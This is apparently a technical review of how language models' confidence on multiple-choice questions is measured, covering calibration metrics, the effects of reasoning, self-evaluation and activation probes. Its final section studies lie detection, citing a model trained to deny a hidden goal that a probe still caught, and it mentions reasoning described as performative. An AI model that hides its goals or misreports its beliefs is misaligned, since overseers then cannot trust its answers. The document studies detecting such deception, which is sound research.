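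Zhu and colleagues gave the same answers to three AI judges. When the judges had to reply at once, their mean accuracy was 55% with the answer alone and 85% with the justification. Part of this rise came from the researchers' selection of answers, which they had balanced so that quick AI verdicts on bare answers were right about half the time. When the judges could reason first, they reached 85% with the answer alone, close to the students' result. A judge with the time and ability to work on the problem may therefore gain less from someone else's reasoning.

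Students checking competition mathematics are a poor substitute for doctors or lawyers checking answers in their own fields. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could be harder to sway because they trust their own knowledge, or easier if the AI uses the authoritative language of their field. An explanation might also save experts time by showing which fact or step to check, even if it doesn't change their verdict.

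## The model's confidence in its letter with and without reasoning

In the MMLU experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to its chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did after reading its explanation. GPT-3.5 chose each letter before writing its explanation. When a model reasons first, its letter still has a probability, but that probability is conditional on the reasoning and so means something different.

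### Reading a probability off the letter

At every point in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. To measure its confidence in a multiple-choice answer, an experimenter takes the probabilities of the option letters at the place where the answer belongs and divides each by their sum:

confidence in option i = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ.

Suppose that for the list from 25 to 100, a model gives B a probability of 0.72, the other three letters a combined 0.18, and all other tokens 0.10. Its confidence in B is B's share of the total for the four letters, 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. This share doesn't show how much probability went to other tokens, so *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) reports the total for the letters separately.

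A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average mismatch. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N)·|c_b − a_b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall into bin b, c_b is their mean confidence and a_b is the share that are right. The table gives an example with ten answers.

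| Confidence | Answers | Right | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean of (p − z)², where p is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.225.

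If the model had instead given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, ECE would be 0, because six of the ten are right. The Brier score would rise to 0.24, because the confidence would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence is informative. Some researchers use another version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the options. It runs from 0 to 2, and a model that gives each of four options 0.25 scores 0.75.

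Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the letter probabilities of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models, trained only to predict text, were close to calibrated on MMLU. Versions trained further as assistants looked badly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities by a fixed amount largely corrected this. With two options, the correction turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.76.

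### Confidence after reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested how reasoning affects the probability a model assigns to its chosen letter, which they took as its confidence. They gave seven models the questions from all 57 MMLU subjects twice, once telling them to give only the letter and once telling them to write at least three steps of reasoning before it.

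All seven models had higher mean confidence when they reasoned first. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. The table shows how calibration changed from direct answering to reasoning first. The "same letter" columns include only the questions on which a model chose the same letter both times. The Brier scores appear to be summed over all the answer options.

| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same letter | Brier, all questions | Brier, same letter |
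|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| LLaMA 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
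| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

Over all questions, ECE rose in five models but fell in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, even though both became more confident. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. ECE then falls whenever accuracy rises more than confidence, so a model can become more confident in its wrong answers and still have a lower ECE.

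The same-letter questions remove this complication. A model's accuracy on them is identical under both prompts, so any change in ECE must come from the probabilities. ECE rose in all seven models, more than tripling in LLaMA 3.1 8B but increasing by only about 0.02 in Gemma, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The harm was slight in GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, whose Brier score didn't change. None of the seven was trained to reason at length, as many newer models are.

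Even on these questions, the experiment differs from cutting a finished response down to its letter, because direct answering changes both what the model computes and what the probability measures. When the model answers directly, the probability of B depends only on the question, rather than on the question and one particular piece of reasoning.

Confidence may have risen more on wrong answers partly because it had more room to rise. It can't exceed 1, and the models were already more confident when they were right. If confidence starts at 0.90 on right answers and 0.65 on wrong ones, it has 3.5 times as much room to rise on the wrong ones. Whatever the cause, a smaller difference in confidence makes it harder for a user to tell right answers from wrong ones.

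The model's confidence rose with reasoning in nearly every subject, including those where reasoning didn't help. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, accuracy changed little and often fell, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

### Why the letter becomes easy to predict

Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models generate each token based on all the text before it. Reasoning that argues for an option therefore makes that option's letter a likely next token. For example, a model that has just miscounted the list as 75 numbers is almost certain to write A.

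An equation makes the point more exactly. If r stands for a piece of reasoning the model might write, its overall chance of ending at B is

P(B | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question)·P(B | question, r).

The letter's probability after one piece of reasoning shows only how likely the model is to give that letter once it has written that reasoning. Suppose six attempts in ten lead to B and four lead to A, and the model gives its letter a probability of 0.99 at the end of each. It looks 99% confident every time, but it answers B only about 60% of the time. The 0.99 leaves out the uncertainty over which reasoning the model will write.

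One of Fu and colleagues' examples doesn't fit this explanation neatly. The model had to pick which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, it described all four as symptoms, including the correct answer, bradycardia (a slow heartbeat). It then chose bradycardia with a confidence about 10 points higher than when it had answered directly, even though its reasoning counted against that answer.

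*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested the explanation on models that answer questions about images. Longer reasoning came with lower confidence, so length alone can't explain the rise. Confidence was higher when the reasoning mentioned the final answer more often, even when that answer was wrong.

Some other factor could raise both mentions and confidence, so the researchers also changed the reasoning directly. In 3,900 responses by the model Qwen3-VL-8B to open-ended questions, they masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed that answer's probability. The table shows how well the probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order.

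| Text before the answer | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.48 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens masked | 0.21 |

Masking the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality. The final answers stayed the same, so a change in accuracy can't explain the recovery. This is good evidence that stating the answer in the reasoning inflates its probability. However, the test used free-form answers, which are easier to find in the text than a choice of option. For example, if option B is 76, the reasoning can indicate B by describing 76 without naming the letter.

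One comparison of confidence in the letter did not use masking. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with images, prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 38% to 46%, but the ranking quality of the letter's probability fell from 0.45 to 0.12. A version of the model trained to reason reached 57% accuracy, and its ranking quality was only down to 0.36. On the other three benchmarks, ranking quality fell more for the version trained to reason than for the prompted one.

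Agreement between repeated answers held up better than the letter's probability. Welch and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and measured the share that gave the most common answer. On MMMU-Pro, the ranking quality of this measure rose from 0.11 without reasoning to 0.43 with prompted reasoning. The equation would suggest this, because repeated attempts include different pieces of reasoning, whereas a single letter's probability is conditional on only one. Agreement is also closer to knowledge in the sense of reliably getting a question right. But it requires several responses to each question, and a model can make the same mistake in all of them.

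The model's confidence may also depend on particular words in its reasoning. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven models reason about questions from MMLU and four other multiple-choice benchmarks, then added "So, the answer is" and measured the letter probabilities. Confidence tended to be higher when the reasoning contained phrases with "option" or "answer", but also when it contained "maybe" or "perhaps", which a person would take as signs of doubt. It tended to be lower when the reasoning contained "denote", "subtract" or "really stuck". The link with "option" fits the idea that reasoning commits the model to an answer. "Denote" and "subtract" may just be more common in reasoning about mathematics questions, on which the models could be less confident for other reasons.

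To test whether the phrases caused overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the ones most strongly linked to high confidence, and in another test told the models to use those phrases. The instruction to avoid them lowered ECE in six of the seven models, but the instruction to use them also lowered it in five. If the phrases caused overconfidence, telling models to use them should not have lowered ECE.

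The result for Phi-4 mini is especially hard to reconcile with a direct effect. When it had to use the phrases, its accuracy fell from 66% to 25% and its ECE was 0.13. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so its mean confidence was at most 38%. The instructions probably changed the models' reasoning in ways that had little to do with these phrases.

### Stopping the reasoning partway

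An experimenter can test whether reasoning leads a model towards a letter by stopping the reasoning partway and seeing which letter is most probable at that point. Carlon and colleagues did this with five open models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. They cut stored reasoning after a set number of tokens, added text to close it, and read the letter probabilities. If a model had finished before the cut, they kept its own answer.

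On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B answered 50.4% of questions correctly with no reasoning. Its accuracy was 60.0% when its reasoning was cut off at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, almost the same as the 76.8% it reached with its full reasoning. As a check, the researchers applied the method to finished reasoning, where it gave the same letter as the model's own answer at least 98% of the time.

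The content of the reasoning mattered, not only its length. Replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning about another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, more than replacing it with shuffled or random tokens did. This may be because the unrelated reasoning supports a particular letter, which the model then chooses.

Carlon and colleagues warn that the method shows which answer is available at a given point, not when the model decided on it. Stopping the reasoning forces the model to answer when it would have continued. If B is the most probable letter after 512 tokens, the model may have settled on B, or B may be slightly ahead while the model is still comparing options. The reasoning may also have contributed nothing to a correct letter at that point, since Qwen3-14B could answer half the questions without any reasoning.

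Responses still unfinished at a late cut are also atypical. Only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's responses on GPQA Diamond were unfinished after 8,192 tokens. Looking only at these can make extra reasoning seem less useful than it is, because they exclude the questions that needed less reasoning.

The experiment also shows how confident a model can be in a wrong answer once it has finished reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a setting for reasoning effort. Carlon and colleagues compared finished reasoning at low or medium effort with high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. The letters were 15 to 26 points more accurate after finished reasoning. Yet the right option had a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21–36% of the finished responses, compared with 0.2–12% of the high-effort responses.

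Whether this counts as better or worse confidence depends on the score used. The finished reasoning had the better Brier score in seven of eight comparisons, but the high-effort reasoning had the better log loss in all eight. Log loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the right option. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, while the Brier score for one question can't exceed 2. A user who needs only the most likely letter would choose the finished reasoning, but one who takes a probability of 0.9999 literally would sometimes be badly misled.

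### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another way to measure confidence is to show the model an answer and ask whether it is true. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "True", whereas the prompted judges described earlier gave a written verdict. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and called it P(True).

Their multiple-choice test used the right option and one random wrong option for each question, rather than the option the model had chosen. Their largest model was fairly well calibrated on this task. Judging its own answers should be harder, because its mistakes are options it already favored, while a random wrong option may be easy to rule out.

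Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers only on open-ended tasks such as trivia, arithmetic and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

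More recent results for P(True) on multiple-choice questions are poor. Yeom and colleagues measured it when their ten open models judged their own MMLU answers in six languages. The mean AUROC was 0.69, the ECE was 0.37 and the Brier score (the version for a single confidence value) was 0.38. Since the models were right 52% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.52 would have produced a Brier score of 0.25. P(True) could still help to rank the answers, but it estimated the chance of being right less accurately than that constant would have.

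Larger models may do better. The models were also given their justifications, so the result doesn't show how they would judge the letter alone. Some of the apparent errors may have come from the questions, because reviewers found major defects, mostly in the translations, in about a quarter of a sample of questions.

P(True) can also change a lot when the answer stays the same. One correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instructions were in English and less than 0.001 when they were in Chinese. In a test on other factual questions, Yeom and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B to the prompt format it uses for reasoning but didn't let it write any reasoning. The median P(True) fell from 1.00 to 0.52, and AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.57.

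Reasoning has no consistent effect on this kind of measure. Welch and colleagues asked models whether their answers were correct and used the probability of "yes" as the measure of confidence. On MMMU-Pro, ranking quality rose from 0.38 to 0.41 when they prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason. It was only 0.11 for the version trained to reason.

Agreement between answers has also done better than P(True) outside multiple choice. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about tables. On the harder of two benchmarks, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.77. Agreement measures, which compared either repeated answers or answers given with the same table in different formats, had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86.

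Training a separate estimator is not an easy solution either. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared many such estimators on the responses of six open reasoning models. The estimator that best separated right answers from wrong ones used the full text of the reasoning, but its AUROC averaged only 0.67 across six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro.

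In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to state their confidence as a number on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate, but the models' stated confidence was often too high. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, while several other models were strongly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models tested were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 points and the worst model by 60.

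Stated confidence can still help people decide which answers to check. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by confidence and simulated checking 200 of them, drawn from each group in proportion to its size. Their estimates of the model's accuracy had a typical error of 2.5 points. Without the grouping, random checking would take about 250 checks to be as precise, so grouping saved about a fifth of the checks.

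## Probes that predict correctness from the answer letter

Letter probabilities and stated confidence are outputs of a model. A probe uses the activations that come before the output, which may hold information missing from the output. Researchers train probes for many purposes, such as detecting lies. With multiple-choice answers, the most direct use is to take the activation at the answer letter and predict whether that letter is correct.

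### Training a probe

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) writes this as

ŷ = σ(w·r + b),

where r is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (2, −1), and the probe had weights (0.5, 1) and b = 0.4. The total would be 1 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.4, and the probability about 0.60. The weights define a direction, and activations that lie further along it get higher scores.

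*LUMOS* gives a typical training recipe:

1. Pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, using an incorrect answer that the model itself has given if there is one.
2. Run each question and answer through the model and record every layer's activation at the last token.
3. For each layer, fit the weights by logistic regression, so that correct answers get high probabilities and incorrect ones low probabilities.
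4. Keep the layer with the best AUROC on a second set of questions, and test its probe on a third.

The model doesn't change. The third set is necessary because the best of 32 layers could score well by luck on the questions used to choose it.

A simpler method than logistic regression is to subtract the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones and use the difference as the direction.

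A probe's accuracy, like a judge's, can be misleading. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), probes on small models labelled the options of five-option mathematics questions as right or wrong with about 80% accuracy, the same score as calling every option wrong. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that a result near the baseline shows only that this kind of probe could not recover the information from that prompt and token, not that the information is absent.

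### What the activation at a letter contains

A letter is usually a single token, but the model computes its activation from all the text before it, and one activation can hold a lot of information. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes inserting the activation from one token of a model's reasoning about a GSM8K problem into the model while it answered the same problem directly. This could lead the model to the right answer, sometimes even when the original reasoning had failed.

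An activation can also hold information that appears in neither the reasoning nor the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), prompts hinted at one of the options. A probe on activations from the end of the reasoning could recover the hinted option even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint and the model chose a different option.

Deleting the reasoning from a finished response can therefore change the activation at the answer letter. The answer-only format uses only the activation computed after the deletion.

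The difference can be large, judging by how strongly a model's answer letter depends on reasoning left in its context. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) inserted finished reasoning into a model's context and asked for the answer. In one set of 1,500 MMLU-Pro trials, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning, 84.2% with it, and 69.6% with all its words in random order. In a similar test, deleting the sentences that stated the answer made no significant difference on MMLU-Pro. Removing only those sentences therefore leaves most of the reasoning's influence in place.

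The activation at a letter also reflects the question, and some questions are easier than others. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right, including on knowledge questions unlike those in training, but did poorly on mathematics.

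A probe at the letter could predict correctness from the question's difficulty without learning anything about the answer. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 50% right. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.74. One remedy is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) does with a within-question AUROC. Forcing the answer letter makes this comparison possible for every MMLU question.

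### Where correctness is easiest to read

Earlier work usually placed the probe at the last token of the question or of the response. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely and found that probes worked better at the exact answer tokens, the ones that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the probes' AUROC for Mistral 7B, then Llama 3 8B, on trivia, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and mathematics.

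| Position of the probe | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.95 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.74, 0.82 |

The signal of correctness was fairly strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. Orgad and colleagues didn't test MMLU, but the letter in a multiple-choice response is the closest equivalent of an answer like "Hartford".

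The answer letter isn't always the best token to probe. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested probes for detecting whether a hint had swayed a model's single-letter answer. The AUROC was higher at the token just before the letter than at the letter itself in three comparisons (0.73 against 0.59, 0.84 against 0.77, and 0.72 against 0.59). However, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and detecting a hint's influence differs from detecting an error. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects more generally to probing at any fixed position, because a model may not carry information about truth forward to the token an experimenter has picked.

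Results also vary by subject. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for MMLU anatomy questions but only 0.61 for abstract algebra, using a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B.

Orgad and colleagues also tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities, which need no training. The exceptions were mainly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. When a probe transfers to another subject, it is not yet clear what it has detected.

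### Four groups of answers

A probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones can succeed by detecting anything that correlates with correctness. An obvious candidate is the model's own verdict on the answer, because models tend to label right answers as correct and wrong ones as incorrect.

Lu designed a test to separate the two. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each gave eight answers to every question in two sets, one of mathematics problems and one asking which actor played a character in a film. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. Lu measured self-judgement by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", and kept a pair only if both probabilities were at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.

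The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model had seen the question about its belief. Lu averaged them within each of the four groups formed by correctness and self-judgement. With R and W for right and wrong, and a plus or minus for endorsed or rejected, the two directions are

correctness direction = [(R₊ − W₊) + (R₋ − W₋)] / 2

self-judgement direction = [(R₊ − R₋) + (W₊ − W₋)] / 2.

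The first direction compares right with wrong answers that received the same verdict, and the second compares endorsed with rejected answers that are either both right or both wrong. The conventional contrast between typical right and typical wrong answers, R₊ − W₋, is the sum of the two directions, so it mixes them.

The table shows an invented example in which each activation has only two numbers. Each score is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction.

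| Group | Average activation | Score on correctness direction (2, 2) | Score on self-judgement direction (0, 6) | First number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | (1, 4) | 10 | 24 | 1 |
| Right, rejected | (1, −2) | −2 | −12 | 1 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 2 | 12 | −1 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −4) | −10 | −24 | −1 |

In every column, right answers that the model endorsed score higher than wrong answers that it rejected, so those two groups can't show whether a direction measures correctness or self-judgement. The middle rows can, because right answers that the model rejected should score higher than wrong answers that it endorsed if the score follows correctness, and lower if it follows self-judgement. In this example, even the correctness direction follows self-judgement.

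### Testing the directions on other subjects

Lu computed the directions on one subject and tested them on the other subject's conflict cases, which are right answers the model rejected and wrong answers it endorsed. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction, predicting self-judgement | Correctness direction, predicting correctness |
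|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | mathematics → films | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | films → mathematics | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics → films | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | films → mathematics | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | mathematics → films | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | films → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3 7B | mathematics → films | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 7B | films → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.44 |

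The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight tests. The correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 in all eight, and the 95% interval excluded 0.5 in seven. In conflict cases, the model rejects every right answer and endorses every wrong one. An AUROC of 0.30 for correctness is therefore also an AUROC of 0.70 for self-judgement, so the correctness direction had mostly captured the model's verdict.

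This also happened when Lu computed the direction without the model's verdicts, by subtracting the average wrong answer from the average right one, as many researchers do. In all eight tests, the resulting direction still tended to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

### Forced letters on MMLU

For MMLU, Lu inserted each of the four letters after 400 questions and used the directions from mathematics and films without refitting them. In all eight combinations of model and source subject, the AUROC was above 0.5 for the self-judgement direction and below 0.5 for the correctness direction. The table shows the number of conflict cases and the gap between the two AUROCs. A gap of 0 would mean that each direction predicted its own target equally well. The arrows point from the original gap to the gap after controlling for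 the letter, its likelihood and the number of tokens.

| Model | Right, rejected | Wrong, endorsed | Gap, fitted on mathematics | Gap, fitted on films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 112 | 189 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.09 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 403 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 169 | 75 | 0.39 → 0.40 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 70 | 128 | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.23 → 0.25 |

The controls address simpler explanations, such as a model favouring the letter A whatever it stands for, or a direction measuring only how likely the model was to write that letter. Lu subtracted the part of each score that the letter, its probability and the token count could predict, then recalculated the AUROCs. All eight gaps on MMLU remained positive, with intervals that excluded zero. Length is a greater concern for the mathematics and film answers, but those gaps also remained after controls for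 length and likelihood.

In the MMLU conflict cases, the model's output probability for the inserted letter ranked correct answers that the model had rejected above wrong answers that it had endorsed, with an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5 7B. The AUROC was near chance for OLMo (0.51) and slightly higher for Llama (0.56). For the two Qwen models, this probability predicted correctness in these cases better than either the model's verdict or the transferred correctness direction.

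Another control replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y, and swapped their meanings to cancel any preference for one letter. The gaps on MMLU remained positive, from 0.19 to 0.60, but four of the eight intervals included zero because two models rejected very few right answers. The verdicts changed a great deal. OLMo confidently endorsed 128 of the 1,200 wrong letters when it answered "Yes" or "No", but 857 when it answered X or Y. Qwen2.5 7B instead rejected more right answers with confidence, rising from 112 to 260 out of 400. Some of this may come from the confidence filter, which drops verdicts that are close to even, but such large changes still make it hard to treat a single verdict as a fixed belief about the answer.

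The verdicts could also contradict one another. The 403 wrong letters that Llama endorsed came from at most 252 questions, so it must have endorsed more than one wrong option on many of them. A person who accepted both 75 and 22 as the length of the same list would not normally count as believing either.

### How far the result reaches

Lu also found evidence that the activations contain some information about correctness. Using all four groups of mathematics and film answers, Lu compared answers to the same question and separated the contributions of correctness and self-judgement. Scores on the transferred correctness direction still rose with correctness in all eight tests. They rose more with self-judgement, which is why the direction failed when the two conflicted.

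Even on new questions from the subject it came from, the correctness direction predicted correctness above chance in only one of eight tests, for Llama on mathematics.

The invented example suggests one possible reason. Right answers there average higher than wrong ones on both numbers, so subtracting the averages gives weight to both. But the second number depends mostly on self-judgement, and it outweighs the first in the conflict cases. A probe that used only the first number would identify every right answer. Logistic regression can learn to discount a misleading number if the training data include enough conflict cases, but subtracting the averages can't. Lu tested a common way of finding a direction, so a probe fitted more carefully to the task might do better.

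*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives some reason to think so. It trained one probe to predict the option marked correct in the answer key and another to predict the option the model chose, on benchmarks including MMLU. The activations contained both signals, and the two diverged. But the model's choice of option is not the same as its verdict on an answer, and the experiment did not isolate cases where that verdict conflicts with the key.

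Lu's models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The mathematics and film results come only from questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, and on which it gave two confident verdicts. For OLMo, only 362 of the 5,549 mathematics questions met these conditions. The results therefore don't show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use.

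For each MMLU question, at least three of the four forced letters differed from the model's own choice. A probe may partly detect that mismatch, which would be absent when the model answers freely.

### Letters with and without the reasoning

No published study appears to compare correctness probes on the same MMLU responses with the reasoning kept and deleted. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares answering directly with reasoning first on 14,042 MMLU questions, but it uses letter probabilities and excludes detectors that need training.

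Several studies have trained probes on responses that include the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model predicted whether the model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct with an AUROC above 0.9. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to identify which activations from the reasoning led the model to the right answer when used in direct answering. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks, and it was 0.88 on one arithmetic task even though the model almost never got the answer right directly. Neither of these two studies shows how well a probe would do on the same answers without the reasoning.

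The closest experiment on MMLU measured when a model's final letter becomes predictable, whether or not the letter is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b at many points and tried to predict the final letter in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, made the model give a letter immediately, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and identify which answer, if any, the model had settled on.

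On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the early answers predicted the final letter well from the start of the reasoning, long before Gemini could. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning on MMLU is performative, meaning the model keeps writing as if undecided when its activations already indicate the answer.

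Part of the gap comes from Gemini's instructions, which let it reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer. This option was meant to discourage it from solving the question itself. Its result therefore shows when the text revealed a choice, and a reader who also knew the subject might have predicted the letter earlier. The warning by Carlon and colleagues also applies, since the model may not have settled on a letter that is available early.

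The difference between the benchmarks still suggests that correctness probes might give similar results in the two formats on MMLU questions that test recall, and more different results on GPQA. Deleting the reasoning should change the activation at the letter less when the letter is predictable before the reasoning begins than when the model has to work out the answer.

Boppana and colleagues also found that a linear probe on a single token did little better than chance at arbitrary points in the reasoning. Their successful probe combined the activations of many tokens. The accuracy of a single-token probe therefore depends heavily on the token's position, which is a reason to compare the formats at the letter itself.

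Comparing bare letters with full responses would require a separate probe for each format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that linear probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested responded mainly to the layout of benchmark prompts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that even ending an instruction to judge a statement with an "Answer" cue shifted the direction that separated true from false statements. A probe trained on full responses could do badly on bare letters simply because the text before the letter looks different.

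Even with separate probes, a higher AUROC with the reasoning left in could have two causes. The reasoning might add information about which option is right, or it might make the model's own verdict easier to detect. Testing both probes on conflict cases would help tell these apart.

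## Detecting an answer the model does not believe

A probe that predicts correctness cannot distinguish a mistake from a lie. Researchers who build lie detectors usually count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone. A model that forgets to count one end of the list from 25 to 100 and answers 75 is wrong but honest. A model that counts 76 but answers 75, perhaps because the user insisted on it, gives an answer it doesn't believe. Both write the letter A, so the letter alone doesn't show whether the model lied. Even a correct letter can be a lie, since a model that believes the answer is 75 could answer 76 to please the user.

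*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. One has the goal and learned in training to deny it, while the other doesn't have it, so only the first is lying. With the reasoning removed, the denials look alike as text, but a probe on the models' activations still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

Judging a response by its letter alone can also make an open refusal look like a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so deliberately. Smith and colleagues suggest that the wrong letter was a compromise between refusing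 and following the format. A judge given only the letter would miss the admission and see a wrong answer to a question the model can normally answer.

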